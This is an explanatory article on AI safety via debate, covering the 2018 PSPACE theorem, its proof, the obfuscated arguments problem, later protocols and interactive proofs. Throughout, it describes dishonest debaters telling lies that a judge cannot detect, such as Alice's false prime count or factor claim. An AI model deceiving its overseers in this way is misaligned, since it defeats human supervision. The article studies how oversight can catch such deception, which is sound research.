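# AI debate with a polynomial-time judge: the PSPACE theorem and its assumption that every question has a fixed answer

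## AI debate and yes/no problems: the background

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue over a question and a judge, typically a person, names the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018. They hoped it would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and they supported that hope with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The theorem covers yes/no problems whose answers are fixed before the debate starts. People mostly ask AI systems for other things, such as plans, drafts and advice.

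### The 2018 game

Some goals are too complicated to write down, so developers ask people to judge a system's behaviour during training, for example by choosing the better of two answers or deciding whether an action was safe. This works as long as they can judge correctly. If the system produces a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied, the judge's opinion is close to a guess. A system trained on such guesses learns to produce proofs that look right.

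Debate adds a second system that gains by exposing the first. A single debate runs as follows:

1. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one, since nobody assigns either of them the job of lying.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit they know in advance.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater gave the more true and useful information.
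5. The payoff is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the winner gains, the loser loses.

In the yes/no form of the game, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no".

A debater's reward depends only on the verdict, so the method produces honest systems only if honesty is the best way to win. The proposal's central claim is that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar must be able to defend every point the opponent might attack, while the opponent can pick the weakest point and ignore the rest. Under the rules, Bob can ignore nine of Alice's arguments and win by refuting the tenth, whereas a speaker in a human debating competition loses marks for leaving arguments unanswered. This lets a short debate stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments, since the debaters follow only the branch they most disagree about.

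Irving, Christiano and Amodei built a website where people could try debate with photographs. The debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat and Bob claims it is a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot concede an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has said so far. Eventually they disagree about a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it. The researchers reported that lying was extremely difficult among players who knew the game. However, the games were informal, no win rates were published, and the question was one that a single pixel can settle.

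The same narrowing is supposed to help the judge of the thousand-page proof. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about only one inference. That inference may still contain terms the judge doesn't know. For example, the debaters might agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows.

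This may not always work with people. Psychologists have documented *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Some good arguments also consist of many weak pieces of evidence, and refuting one piece should not defeat the whole argument. The proposed remedy is to make debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its confidence is overstated. Other questions are too hard to settle in a short debate. The judge should then reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully defends that admission, since otherwise "nobody can know" would win every time.

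Whether people judge debates well enough has to be tested empirically. The theorem avoids this issue by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that makes no errors. However, a question must be defined much more exactly for an algorithm than for a person.

### Questions as strings

An algorithm takes its input as a *string*, a finite row of symbols. Almost anything definite can be written this way. For example, a friendship network of four people can be written as a table with a row and a column for each person, with a 1 where two people are friends and a 0 elsewhere. Joining the rows end to end gives a string of 16 symbols. Complexity theorists measure difficulty against the length of the input string.

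A *decision problem* is a class of questions, each with the answer yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes such a problem as corresponding to a set in which one wishes to decide membership, and gives the example of PRIMES, the problem of telling whether a number is prime. In binary notation, the answer is yes for the input 111 (seven) and no for 1001 (nine). The *language* of a decision problem is the set of all inputs whose correct answer is yes, so answering a question means finding out whether the input string belongs to the language. The language of PRIMES is infinite and begins 10, 11, 101, 111, 1011.

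The set assigns an answer to every string, even a meaningless one. In Aalto University's *CS-E4530 Computational Complexity Theory / Lecture 3*, an input that does not properly encode an instance of the problem gets the output 0, for no. Difficulty is a property of the whole class of questions, not of any single question. "Is 7 prime?" is trivial because a program can just print "yes", but answering correctly for every number with one program can be hard.

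### Time, short proofs and memory

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, up to a constant factor. On an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million, while an exponential one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible" and write P for the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The match is imperfect, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but infeasible, and some algorithms that are not polynomial are still usable in practice.

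Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, describes a problem that seems to fall outside P. Your boss at Meta wants you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can easily check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs. But even 1,000 people form more than 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method for finding a suitable group that is significantly faster than trying them all.

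In the decision version of this problem, the input is a network and a number k, and the question is whether the network contains k people who are all friends with each other. This problem is in *NP*, the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the list of names. Nobody knows of a comparably short way to prove that no such group exists. NP is therefore the class of problems whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time judge can verify using evidence from one expert whom the judge need not trust.

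*PSPACE* is the class of decision problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A game shows how the memory a problem needs can differ from the time it takes. Two players share one token on a map of towns with one-way roads. They take turns moving it along a road to a town it has not yet visited, and a player who cannot move loses. The question is whether the player to move can force a win. Suppose the token starts at A, with roads from A to B, from A to C, from B to D and from C back to A. Moving to B loses, because the opponent then moves to D, which has no roads out. The answer is still yes, because the player can move to C instead, and the only road from there leads back to A, which the token has already visited.

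If the map has twenty towns besides the starting one, there may be as many as 20 factorial complete routes, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program can work through all of them with very little memory, because it stores the route it is currently exploring and a note of which turnings it has tried, and erases each route once it has determined who wins.

A full winning strategy would prove a "yes" answer in this game, but it must include a reply to every move the opponent might make at every turn, so it can be astronomically long. No one knows of a short proof that could replace it. Complexity theorists have shown that this game is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, in the sense that if its "yes" answers had short, checkable proofs, so would the "yes" answers of every other problem in PSPACE.

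### Does PSPACE go beyond NP?

Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, since a program can test all the candidate proofs one at a time and reuse the same memory. Most theorists expect PSPACE to be strictly larger, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it. That is worth checking, because AI systems have settled questions this year that had been open for decades.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whose autumn course on alignment theory includes the debate paper, went through the 372 results that OpenAI released in October and noted that P ≠ NP was not among them, "surely not for lack of trying" (*Podcast about the Topic*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it must take to solve a basic NP problem, but its algorithm is still far from polynomial. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue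 of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Fortnow judged that this proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, and on December 3 he still described P versus NP as open.

The evidence that NP ≠ PSPACE is still unproven is less direct. *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (September 2026), a paper on the foundations of quantum cryptography, discusses whether the existence of a certain cryptographic building block would imply P ≠ PSPACE, and reports that no such implication is known. There would be no reason to ask this if anyone had already proved P ≠ PSPACE. A proof that NP ≠ PSPACE would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, because P lies inside NP. The paper predates the October results, but Fortnow's assessment of the available techniques does not.

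If NP and PSPACE turned out to be equal, the debate theorem would still be true but less impressive, because one expert with a written proof could in principle do everything that two debaters can.

### The theorem, and what people ask for

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. *Optimal play* means that each debater uses the best strategy that exists, with no limit on computation. With one expert and no opponent, the same judge can decide only problems in NP. Adding the second debater therefore lets the judge go beyond problems with short proofs to problems like the token game, and the proof treats a debate as a game of that kind.

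Much of what people want from an AI system is a solution to a *search problem*, where the task is to find an object and many objects may be acceptable. The travelling salesman problem has both a yes/no version and a search version. Aalto University's lecture gives the yes/no version: is there a tour that starts at a given point, visits every other point exactly once and returns, with total weight at most W? In the search version, the task is to find such a tour. If four towns sit at the corners of a square with sides of one kilometre, the yes/no answer is yes for W = 4 and no for W = 3. But there are two four-kilometre tours from any starting town, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. A judge with only the clockwise tour on the answer sheet would wrongly fail a debater who proposed the other.

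Other requests depend on somebody's judgement. Theorists model this with an *oracle*, a black box that an algorithm can consult as it runs and that answers each question in one step. For example, a program can pick the best of fifty essays by asking the oracle forty-nine times which of two essays is better. As long as the answers are consistent, the program finds the winner, and the analysis doesn't depend on how the oracle works. In debate theory, the oracle represents human judgement. Using an oracle makes the step count well defined, but it doesn't explain where the answers come from or why anyone should regard them as correct.

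One example in the 2018 proposal is the question "Where should I go on vacation?", with Alaska and Bali as the candidate answers. The theorem is about membership in a language, which is a set of strings. Nobody has specified the set of strings for which "Bali" is the right answer, and two sensible people with the same budget might choose differently. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the theorem guarantees for this question.

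## Building the judge and playing the game: the proof step by step

The proof begins by replacing the person who chooses between Alaska and Bali with an algorithm, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) calls H. H reads the question q and any statements the debaters have made, then outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". It must run in polynomial time, while the debaters may compute for as long as they like. The questions H can decide depend on how many statements the debaters make before its verdict.

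### Adding one statement at a time

With no debaters, H has to answer alone. It outputs H(q), and the problems it can decide are those in P.

Now suppose Alice makes one statement x, of polynomial length, before the verdict. The answer is "yes" if some x makes H output 1, which logicians write as ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there is". The problems that can be written this way form the class NP. In the Facebook problem, x is the list of 300 names.

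Next, Bob replies with a statement y. Alice now needs an x that wins against every possible reply, so the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), with ∀ for "for all". Suppose Meta wants to know whether closing 50 accounts could break up every group of 300 mutual friends. Alice names 50 accounts. If closing them would leave a group of 300 intact, Bob names that group. H only has to check that Bob's 300 people are all friends with each other and that none of them is on Alice's list. Without Bob, Alice would have to prove that no such group remains, and nobody knows a short way to do that in general.

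Each further statement adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. The classes for each fixed number of statements together make up the polynomial hierarchy.

| Statements before the verdict | Condition for "yes" | Class | Comparable way of training an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning, where the system copies the judge's own answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning, where the judge scores the system's answers |
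| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The right-hand column is Irving and colleagues' analogy. Most theorists expect every rung to contain problems that the rung below lacks. Nobody has proved this for any rung, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

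In the bottom row, the number of statements may grow with the length of the question. This is the setting of the PSPACE theorem, Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper. The theorem allows a separate judge for each problem, so the judge for counting primes and the judge for Go are different algorithms. For Go with a turn limit, the debaters can play the game to settle whether the first player can force a win. The judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score, which a novice could do.

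The published proof is two sentences long because it relies mostly on a textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE can take the form in the bottom row. The standard explanation of this theorem uses a small logic game.

### A formula to play

A *quantified Boolean formula* is built from variables that can each be true or false. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and introduces every variable with "there is" or "for all". As Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, points out, tying every variable to a quantifier in this way gives the formula a definite truth value. Here is one from *CISC 462 — Lecture 21*, with the variables renamed:

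There is x, for all y, there is z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

Alice sets the "there is" variables and tries to make the part after the colon true. Bob sets the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. They move in the order of the quantifiers, so Alice sets x, Bob sets y and Alice sets z. The judge then substitutes the three values and checks whether the part after the colon is true.

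Alice should set x to true, which satisfies the first bracket whatever happens later. The other two brackets together require exactly one of y and z to be true. Alice moves after Bob, so she sets z to the opposite of y:

- If Bob sets y to true, Alice sets z to false. The brackets become (true or true), (true or false) and (false or true), so all three hold.
- If Bob sets y to false, Alice sets z to true. The brackets become (true or false), (false or true) and (true or false), and again all three hold.

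If Alice had opened by setting x to false, Bob could have won at once by setting y to false, because that would make the first bracket false.

If Bob instead chooses y last, the formula becomes "there is x, there is z, for all y", followed by the same three brackets. Alice must choose z before she sees y, and Bob copies her choice. If z is true, he sets y to true and the last bracket fails. If z is false, he sets y to false and the middle bracket fails. Alice loses whatever she does, although the judge applies the same test to the same three variables. Changing the test can also let Bob win. If the original order stands but the last bracket reads (y or not z), he wins by setting y to false, because Alice then needs z to be both true and false.

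In each version, one player could force a win. This holds for every finite game in which the players take turns, see all the moves, use no dice and cannot draw. We can show this by marking the end of every possible line of play with its winner, then working backward one move at a time. A position where Alice moves is marked as hers if at least one option leads to a position marked as hers, and as Bob's otherwise. The same rule applies to Bob's moves, with the names swapped. Every position gets exactly one mark, and the player whose mark is on the opening position can win by always moving to positions with that mark. The argument requires the judge to give one fixed verdict on each finished game.

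So Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, and we can tell whether it is true from who wins when both sides play perfectly.

### Why the formulas cover all of PSPACE

Two things need proof. Games of this kind must not go beyond PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE must turn into one.

The method from the token game can evaluate a quantified formula in polynomial space, since a program can try every setting of the variables in turn and reuse the same memory. The same search works for any debate with polynomially many statements and a polynomial-time judge. Debate can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which is why Irving and colleagues could write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

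The other half is more surprising, because a program in PSPACE may run for an exponentially long time and the judge can't rerun it. Bun gives the proof as a game. A snapshot records the program's full state after a step, which consists of the contents of its memory and the point it has reached in its instructions. If the program uses a polynomial amount of memory, a snapshot fits into a polynomial number of bits, m, so at most 2ᵐ different snapshots exist. A program that returned to an earlier snapshot would loop forever, so one that always halts must finish within 2ᵐ steps.

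Alice claims that the program ends in "yes", which means that a chain of at most 2ᵐ steps leads from the starting snapshot to the accepting one. They debate this as follows:

1. Alice names the snapshot she says the program reaches halfway.
2. Bob chooses a half, either from the start to her midpoint or from her midpoint to the end.
3. Alice names the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue for m rounds.
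4. The last two snapshots are supposed to be at most one step apart. The judge runs the program for one step and sees whether they are.

If the answer is "yes", Alice names the true midpoints, so her remaining claim is true whichever halves Bob picks. If the answer is "no", at least one half of the chain is false whatever midpoint she names, because if both halves were possible, the whole chain would be too. Bob picks a false half each time. If a snapshot takes 1,000 bits, the program may run for as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but the debate takes 1,000 rounds.

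To finish the proof, we have to turn this game into a formula of polynomial length. We can write each level as "there is a midpoint such that, *for all* choices of a half, that half is possible". The smaller claim then appears only once per level, and the formula's length grows roughly with m². If we instead wrote "the left half is possible and the right half is possible", each level would contain two copies of the smaller claim, and after 1,000 levels the formula would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces. The second debater matters because Bob's right to choose either half replaces the second copy.

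The construction predates AI debate by decades. In 1981, theorists working on alternating Turing machines used alternating "there is" and "for all" moves to characterise PSPACE.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving idea with a more familiar problem, counting the primes below some number. Checking whether one number is prime is fast, but there may be too many numbers to check.

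Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16. In fact there are 6: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She must split her total between the lower and upper half of the range, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to it. Bob picks the half whose figure is wrong, and Alice splits that one in turn. One possible debate goes like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
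|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't have got rid of it, because two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total. If she had started with 6 and told the truth throughout, her count for every half Bob picked would have been right, and he would have lost.

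Narrowing a range of 16 numbers to one takes four halvings, and a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, takes 100. For the larger range, the judge does 100 additions and tests one number for primality. The best algorithm the 2018 paper cites for counting primes directly needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵, on the same range.

The same protocol can check a long simulation, for example of a physical system. Alice gives the state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until a single step remains for the judge to check. This works only if each step fully determines the next. When the steps include random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the theorem. "AI safety via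 debate" (2018) expresses doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when the simulated world is chaotic.

### What optimal play asks of the debaters

The judge's job in the prime debate was easy because Bob did the hard part. In each round, he had to know which of Alice's two counts was wrong, and the protocol doesn't help him find it. If he had picked 0–7 in the first round, where Alice's count of 4 was correct, she could have told the truth from then on and won. The judge would have made no error and still reached the false verdict that there are 7 primes below 16. If Bob guesses at random and Alice puts her lie in only one half each time, he catches her one time in 16. On a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, his chance is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

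Only the debater with the right answer needs to play perfectly, since a winning strategy beats every opponent. But nobody knows beforehand which debater that is. An honest Alice must be able to produce the correct midpoint of an exponentially long computation, and an honest Bob must be able to tell whether her midpoint is correct. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes the original framework as assuming that the honest strategy can simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps.

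Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest and would only miss an argument now and then, but they conceded that this hope was far from a solid argument. They also noted that the debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. This is easy to arrange by using the same trained network for both, but equal strength isn't enough.

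The difficulty is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which an honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that N is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors into intervals and asserts that no interval contains a factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but to identify it he would have to find a factor of N, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. So he guesses, almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor, and loses. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can win without any advantage over him. The judge can't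 just trust Bob when he says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. The same problem arose when people debated physics problems in early tests of the method.

Researchers have since found ways around the problem for some arguments. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He gives a probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true, and she must pick one and say whether his figure is too high or too low. Suppose she splits a claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his figure is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If each claim splits into only a few parts, Bob doesn't need much more computation than Alice.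 However, the protocol rejects even correct arguments from an honest Alice if her only arguments are ones that a small error in a single part would overturn.

How much work this takes depends on how fragile the argument is. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field support it. Say there are 99 papers and Alice asserts that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding a false assertion, without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice had asserted that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false assertion could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, Bob can object that such an argument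 is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

The paper measures this fragility with a number ρ, the *fractional block sensitivity*, which is about 4 for the 66 papers. At each level of the debate, Bob's chance of following the error is at least 1 in ρ, so over d levels it is at least 1 in ρᵈ. Catching a lie reliably therefore takes roughly ρᵈ runs of the debate. With three levels of 99 subclaims each and ρ = 4, that is about 64 runs, multiplied by a modest factor for near-certainty, while a judge who checks everything has to check 970,299 endpoints. Debate saves no work on an argument that N has no factors. If each claim splits into two halves that must both be true, ρ is 2, and 100 levels need about 2¹⁰⁰ runs, as many as there are numbers to check.

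Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than ρᵈ if it can only query the judge and receive the answers. This bound does not apply to the 2018 theorem because its Bob has unlimited computing power and knows where the flaw is.

### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a lot. In the snapshot debate, 1,000 midpoints of 1,000 bits each make a transcript of about a million bits. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge can skip nearly all of it. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript combined that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power and do not count the length of the transcript.

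Their main theorem is that the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those the judge can decide by inspecting O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the input. The "/poly" means that the program also gets a hint of polynomial length. The hint can depend on the input's length but not its contents, so all million-bit inputs share the same hint. There doesn't have to be a method for computing the hint. The hint makes PSPACE/poly somewhat larger than PSPACE.

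The proof relies on the debaters checking each other's account of the judge's work, which the paper calls *cross-examination*. Any polynomial-time judge can run as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. After the ordinary debate, one debater writes down the output of every gate in the judge's circuit, and the other points to a gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, looks up that gate's output and two inputs, and checks whether they match. If all the stated outputs are correct, the final gate's output is the verdict.

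The three-variable formula shows how this works, though it is too small for the method to help. Suppose Alice blunders and all three variables are true, so that the last bracket, (not y or not z), is false. She writes that this bracket is true and that the whole formula therefore holds. Bob points to the bracket. The judge checks the value Alice wrote against y and z and sees that she is wrong, so the judge doesn't need to evaluate the other two brackets.

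For a circuit with m gates, the pointer takes log₂ m bits and the lookup takes three more. A judge whose circuit has a million gates therefore reads 23 bits instead of evaluating the whole circuit.

The hint is necessary for the converse, that anything the judge can decide with so few queries lies in PSPACE/poly. A judge who makes a × log₂ n queries, each with two possible answers, can see at most nᵃ different sequences of answers. The hint can therefore be a polynomial-size table that lists, for every sequence, where to look next and what to decide at the end. The debate can also be short, because the debaters can skip any round the judge never looks at. The honest debater imagines some reply to the missing round and continues from there.

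Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries. This number is log₂ of a million, and it is better read as a minimum than as typical. With 19 yes-or-no queries, a judge can reach fewer than 2¹⁹, or 524,288, different positions over all possible debates. That is too few if any of the million bits might change the answer, as when the problem is whether the number of 1s is even. Letting the judge use randomness and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three queries. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, it is 43 queries if the circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, which is still very few.

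However, each query here reads one bit of a written-out computation, not one sentence of an argument. Alice can list the judge's gates only if she knows the judge's circuit, and the paper leaves open what happens when the judge is a large language model whose workings the debaters can't use, or when the verdict depends on asking a person. It also leaves open whether the number of queries stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could still find a bad gate, since he can rerun a polynomial-time computation and compare. He needs unlimited power earlier, during the debate, to know which half of Alice's argument is false.

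## Choosing between two routes to PSPACE: interactive proofs and two opponents

Debate relies on Bob to find the false half of Alice's argument. An *interactive proof* can catch a liar without a second debater. One untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier who runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. IP is the class of decision problems that such a verifier can settle, and in 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. A single prover facing random questions can therefore establish as much as two debaters playing optimally, and people often explain debate by analogy with this theorem. But the two proofs work very differently, and the difference matters once the judge has to consult a person.

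### One prover and random questions

The verifier needs its random coins. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the verifier could check the transcript without any interaction. A transcript of polynomial length is a short proof, so interactive proofs would cover only the problems in NP.

Random questions are powerful when the verifier combines them with algebra. The main tool is *sum-check*, a protocol for verifying a sum that is too long for the verifier to compute. For example, if 1 means true and 0 means false, the formula "x₁ or x₂" matches the polynomial f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which equals 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 in the other three cases. Adding up f over all four cases therefore gives 3, the number of settings that make the formula true.

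Suppose the prover claims this total, and the verifier wants to check it without going through the cases. They calculate modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100.

1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up the two cases for x₂, and sends the result, f(x₁, 0) + f(x₁, 1) = x₁ + 1.
2. The verifier sets x₁ to 0 and then to 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x₁ between 0 and 100, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 6 there, so the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6.
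4. The prover sends f(5, x₂) = 5 − 4x₂. The verifier sets x₂ to 0 and 1, gets 5 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 6.
5. The verifier picks a random value for x₂, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives −7. The verifier works out f(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 directly and accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 4, which would mean that the formula is always true. It needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it sends the constant 2. The correct polynomial, x₁ + 1, equals 2 only at x₁ = 1, so any of the other 100 challenges leaves the prover defending another false total. If the challenge is 5, it must show that the remaining sum is 2, when it is really 6. It sends the constant 1, which agrees with the correct polynomial, 5 − 4x₂, only at x₂ = 1. If the verifier then picks 3, the prover's polynomial gives 1, but the verifier calculates −7 and rejects the claim.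 The lie goes undetected about 2% of the time, and no other lie does better, because two different straight lines meet in at most one point.

The verifier has to choose challenges beyond 0 and 1. If it picked only 0s and 1s, the protocol would amount to testing one of the four cases at random, and the lie would survive three times in four. With 100 variables joined by "or", only one case out of 2¹⁰⁰ is false, and a random test would almost never find it. Sum-check takes 100 rounds on this formula, and if the verifier calculates modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the false claim survives with a probability below one in 10²⁸, because the algebra makes the one false case affect the result at nearly every point the verifier might pick.

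To get from counting to PSPACE, the protocol must also handle quantifiers. "For all y" becomes the value at y = 0 times the value at y = 1, and "there is" combines the two values the same way "or" does. Each quantifier can double the highest power in the polynomial, so after 100 of them the prover's messages could be far too long to send. Shamir avoided this by first rewriting the formula so that the powers stay low.

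Sum-check has one advantage over debate. In the obfuscated argument about the number N with two secret prime factors, Bob lost because he couldn't find the false subclaim. But "x times y equals N, and both are greater than 1" can be written as a formula, and Alice's claim that N is prime is then equivalent to claiming that the number of settings that make the formula true is zero. Sum-check would expose that claim as false even if nobody knew a factor. However, an honest prover defending a true claim this way might have to add up exponentially many terms.

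### Two opponents and no coins

The debate theorem builds on the *alternating Turing machine*, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described in 1981. Li and colleagues trace the idea of provers with unlimited computing power convincing a polynomial-time verifier back to that work. An alternating machine can have several possible next steps at each point, whereas an ordinary program has exactly one. Each branching point is either existential or universal. An existential point accepts if at least one of its next steps leads to acceptance, and a universal point accepts only if all of them do. Alternating machines can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time.

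Nobody can build a machine that follows every branch at once, but two players can simulate one, with Alice choosing at the existential points and Bob at the universal ones. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) defines a strategy for the existential side as a tree that keeps one branch at each existential point and every branch at each universal point. In the three-variable formula game, Alice's winning tree has two complete lines of play, one for each value Bob can give y. If Bob had 50 such choices, her tree would have 2⁵⁰ lines, and the judge would see only one. One is enough because Bob's choices determine which line is played, and if Alice loses on any line in her tree, an optimal Bob will choose such a line.

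| | Interactive proof | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | One prover | Two opponents |
| What exposes a lie | A random challenge | An opponent who knows where the lie is |
| What the judge evaluates at the end | A polynomial at arbitrary numbers | A formula at true/false values |
| Chance of a wrong verdict | Tiny but not zero | Zero if the honest side plays optimally |

Debates can use coins too. Gezer's verifier can decide every problem in P with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, however long the input is. The prover reports what several reading heads see on the input, while the verifier secretly follows one of them to check for lies. Adding an opponent doesn't automatically remove the algebra either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 1997 protocol by Feige and Kilian that combines two competing provers with algebraic techniques to settle PSPACE problems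 in fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs need. The 2018 theorem avoids algebra because in its proof the debaters just play the game.

### Asking a person for the value of "5 or 3"

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier easily worked out that "5 or 3" equals −7 because it had the formula. Now suppose the values come from a client who is considering a contract with two optional clauses. The client can say whether they would accept the version with clause 1 but not clause 2. But it makes no sense to ask whether they would accept a contract in which clause 1 has the value 5 and clause 2 has the value 3.

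The verifier could reconstruct the missing number from ordinary answers. For two clauses,

f(5, 3) = 8 f(0, 0) − 12 f(0, 1) − 10 f(1, 0) + 15 f(1, 1).

If the client rejects only the version with neither clause, this gives −12 − 10 + 15 = −7, as before. But every answer has a nonzero weight, so changing any answer changes the result. The verifier therefore has to ask about all four versions, or about all 2¹⁰⁰ if there are 100 optional clauses. The prover could supply the number, but the verifier would have nothing to check it against.

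No protocol that treats the client as a black box can fix this. Suppose the question is whether the client would accept every version of the 100-clause contract. In a debate, Bob names a version the client would reject, and the judge checks it with one query to the client.

With a single prover, suppose a protocol works when the client accepts everything, and its verifier asks the client at most a million questions. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ versions, so the verifier asks about at least one of them with probability below one in 10²⁴. If a second client rejects that version and accepts all the others, a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest prover did with the first client. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking about that version, so it almost certainly reaches the same verdict, which is now false. Theorists can extend this to a single oracle that defeats every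 possible verifier by planting a different exception for each one, at different input lengths.

A result *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved gets access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that it is "actually false" once computations can use a black box, citing two papers from 1994. One of these, by Chang and colleagues, proved that the equality fails with probability one for a random oracle. (This requires a less lopsided question than the one about the contract, because a client who answered at random would almost certainly reject some version.) But the equality doesn't fail for every oracle. If the oracle answers one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the verifier can decide everything in PSPACE without a prover. A person's answers aren't random, but a protocol that uses the person only as a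 black box can't exploit any pattern in them.

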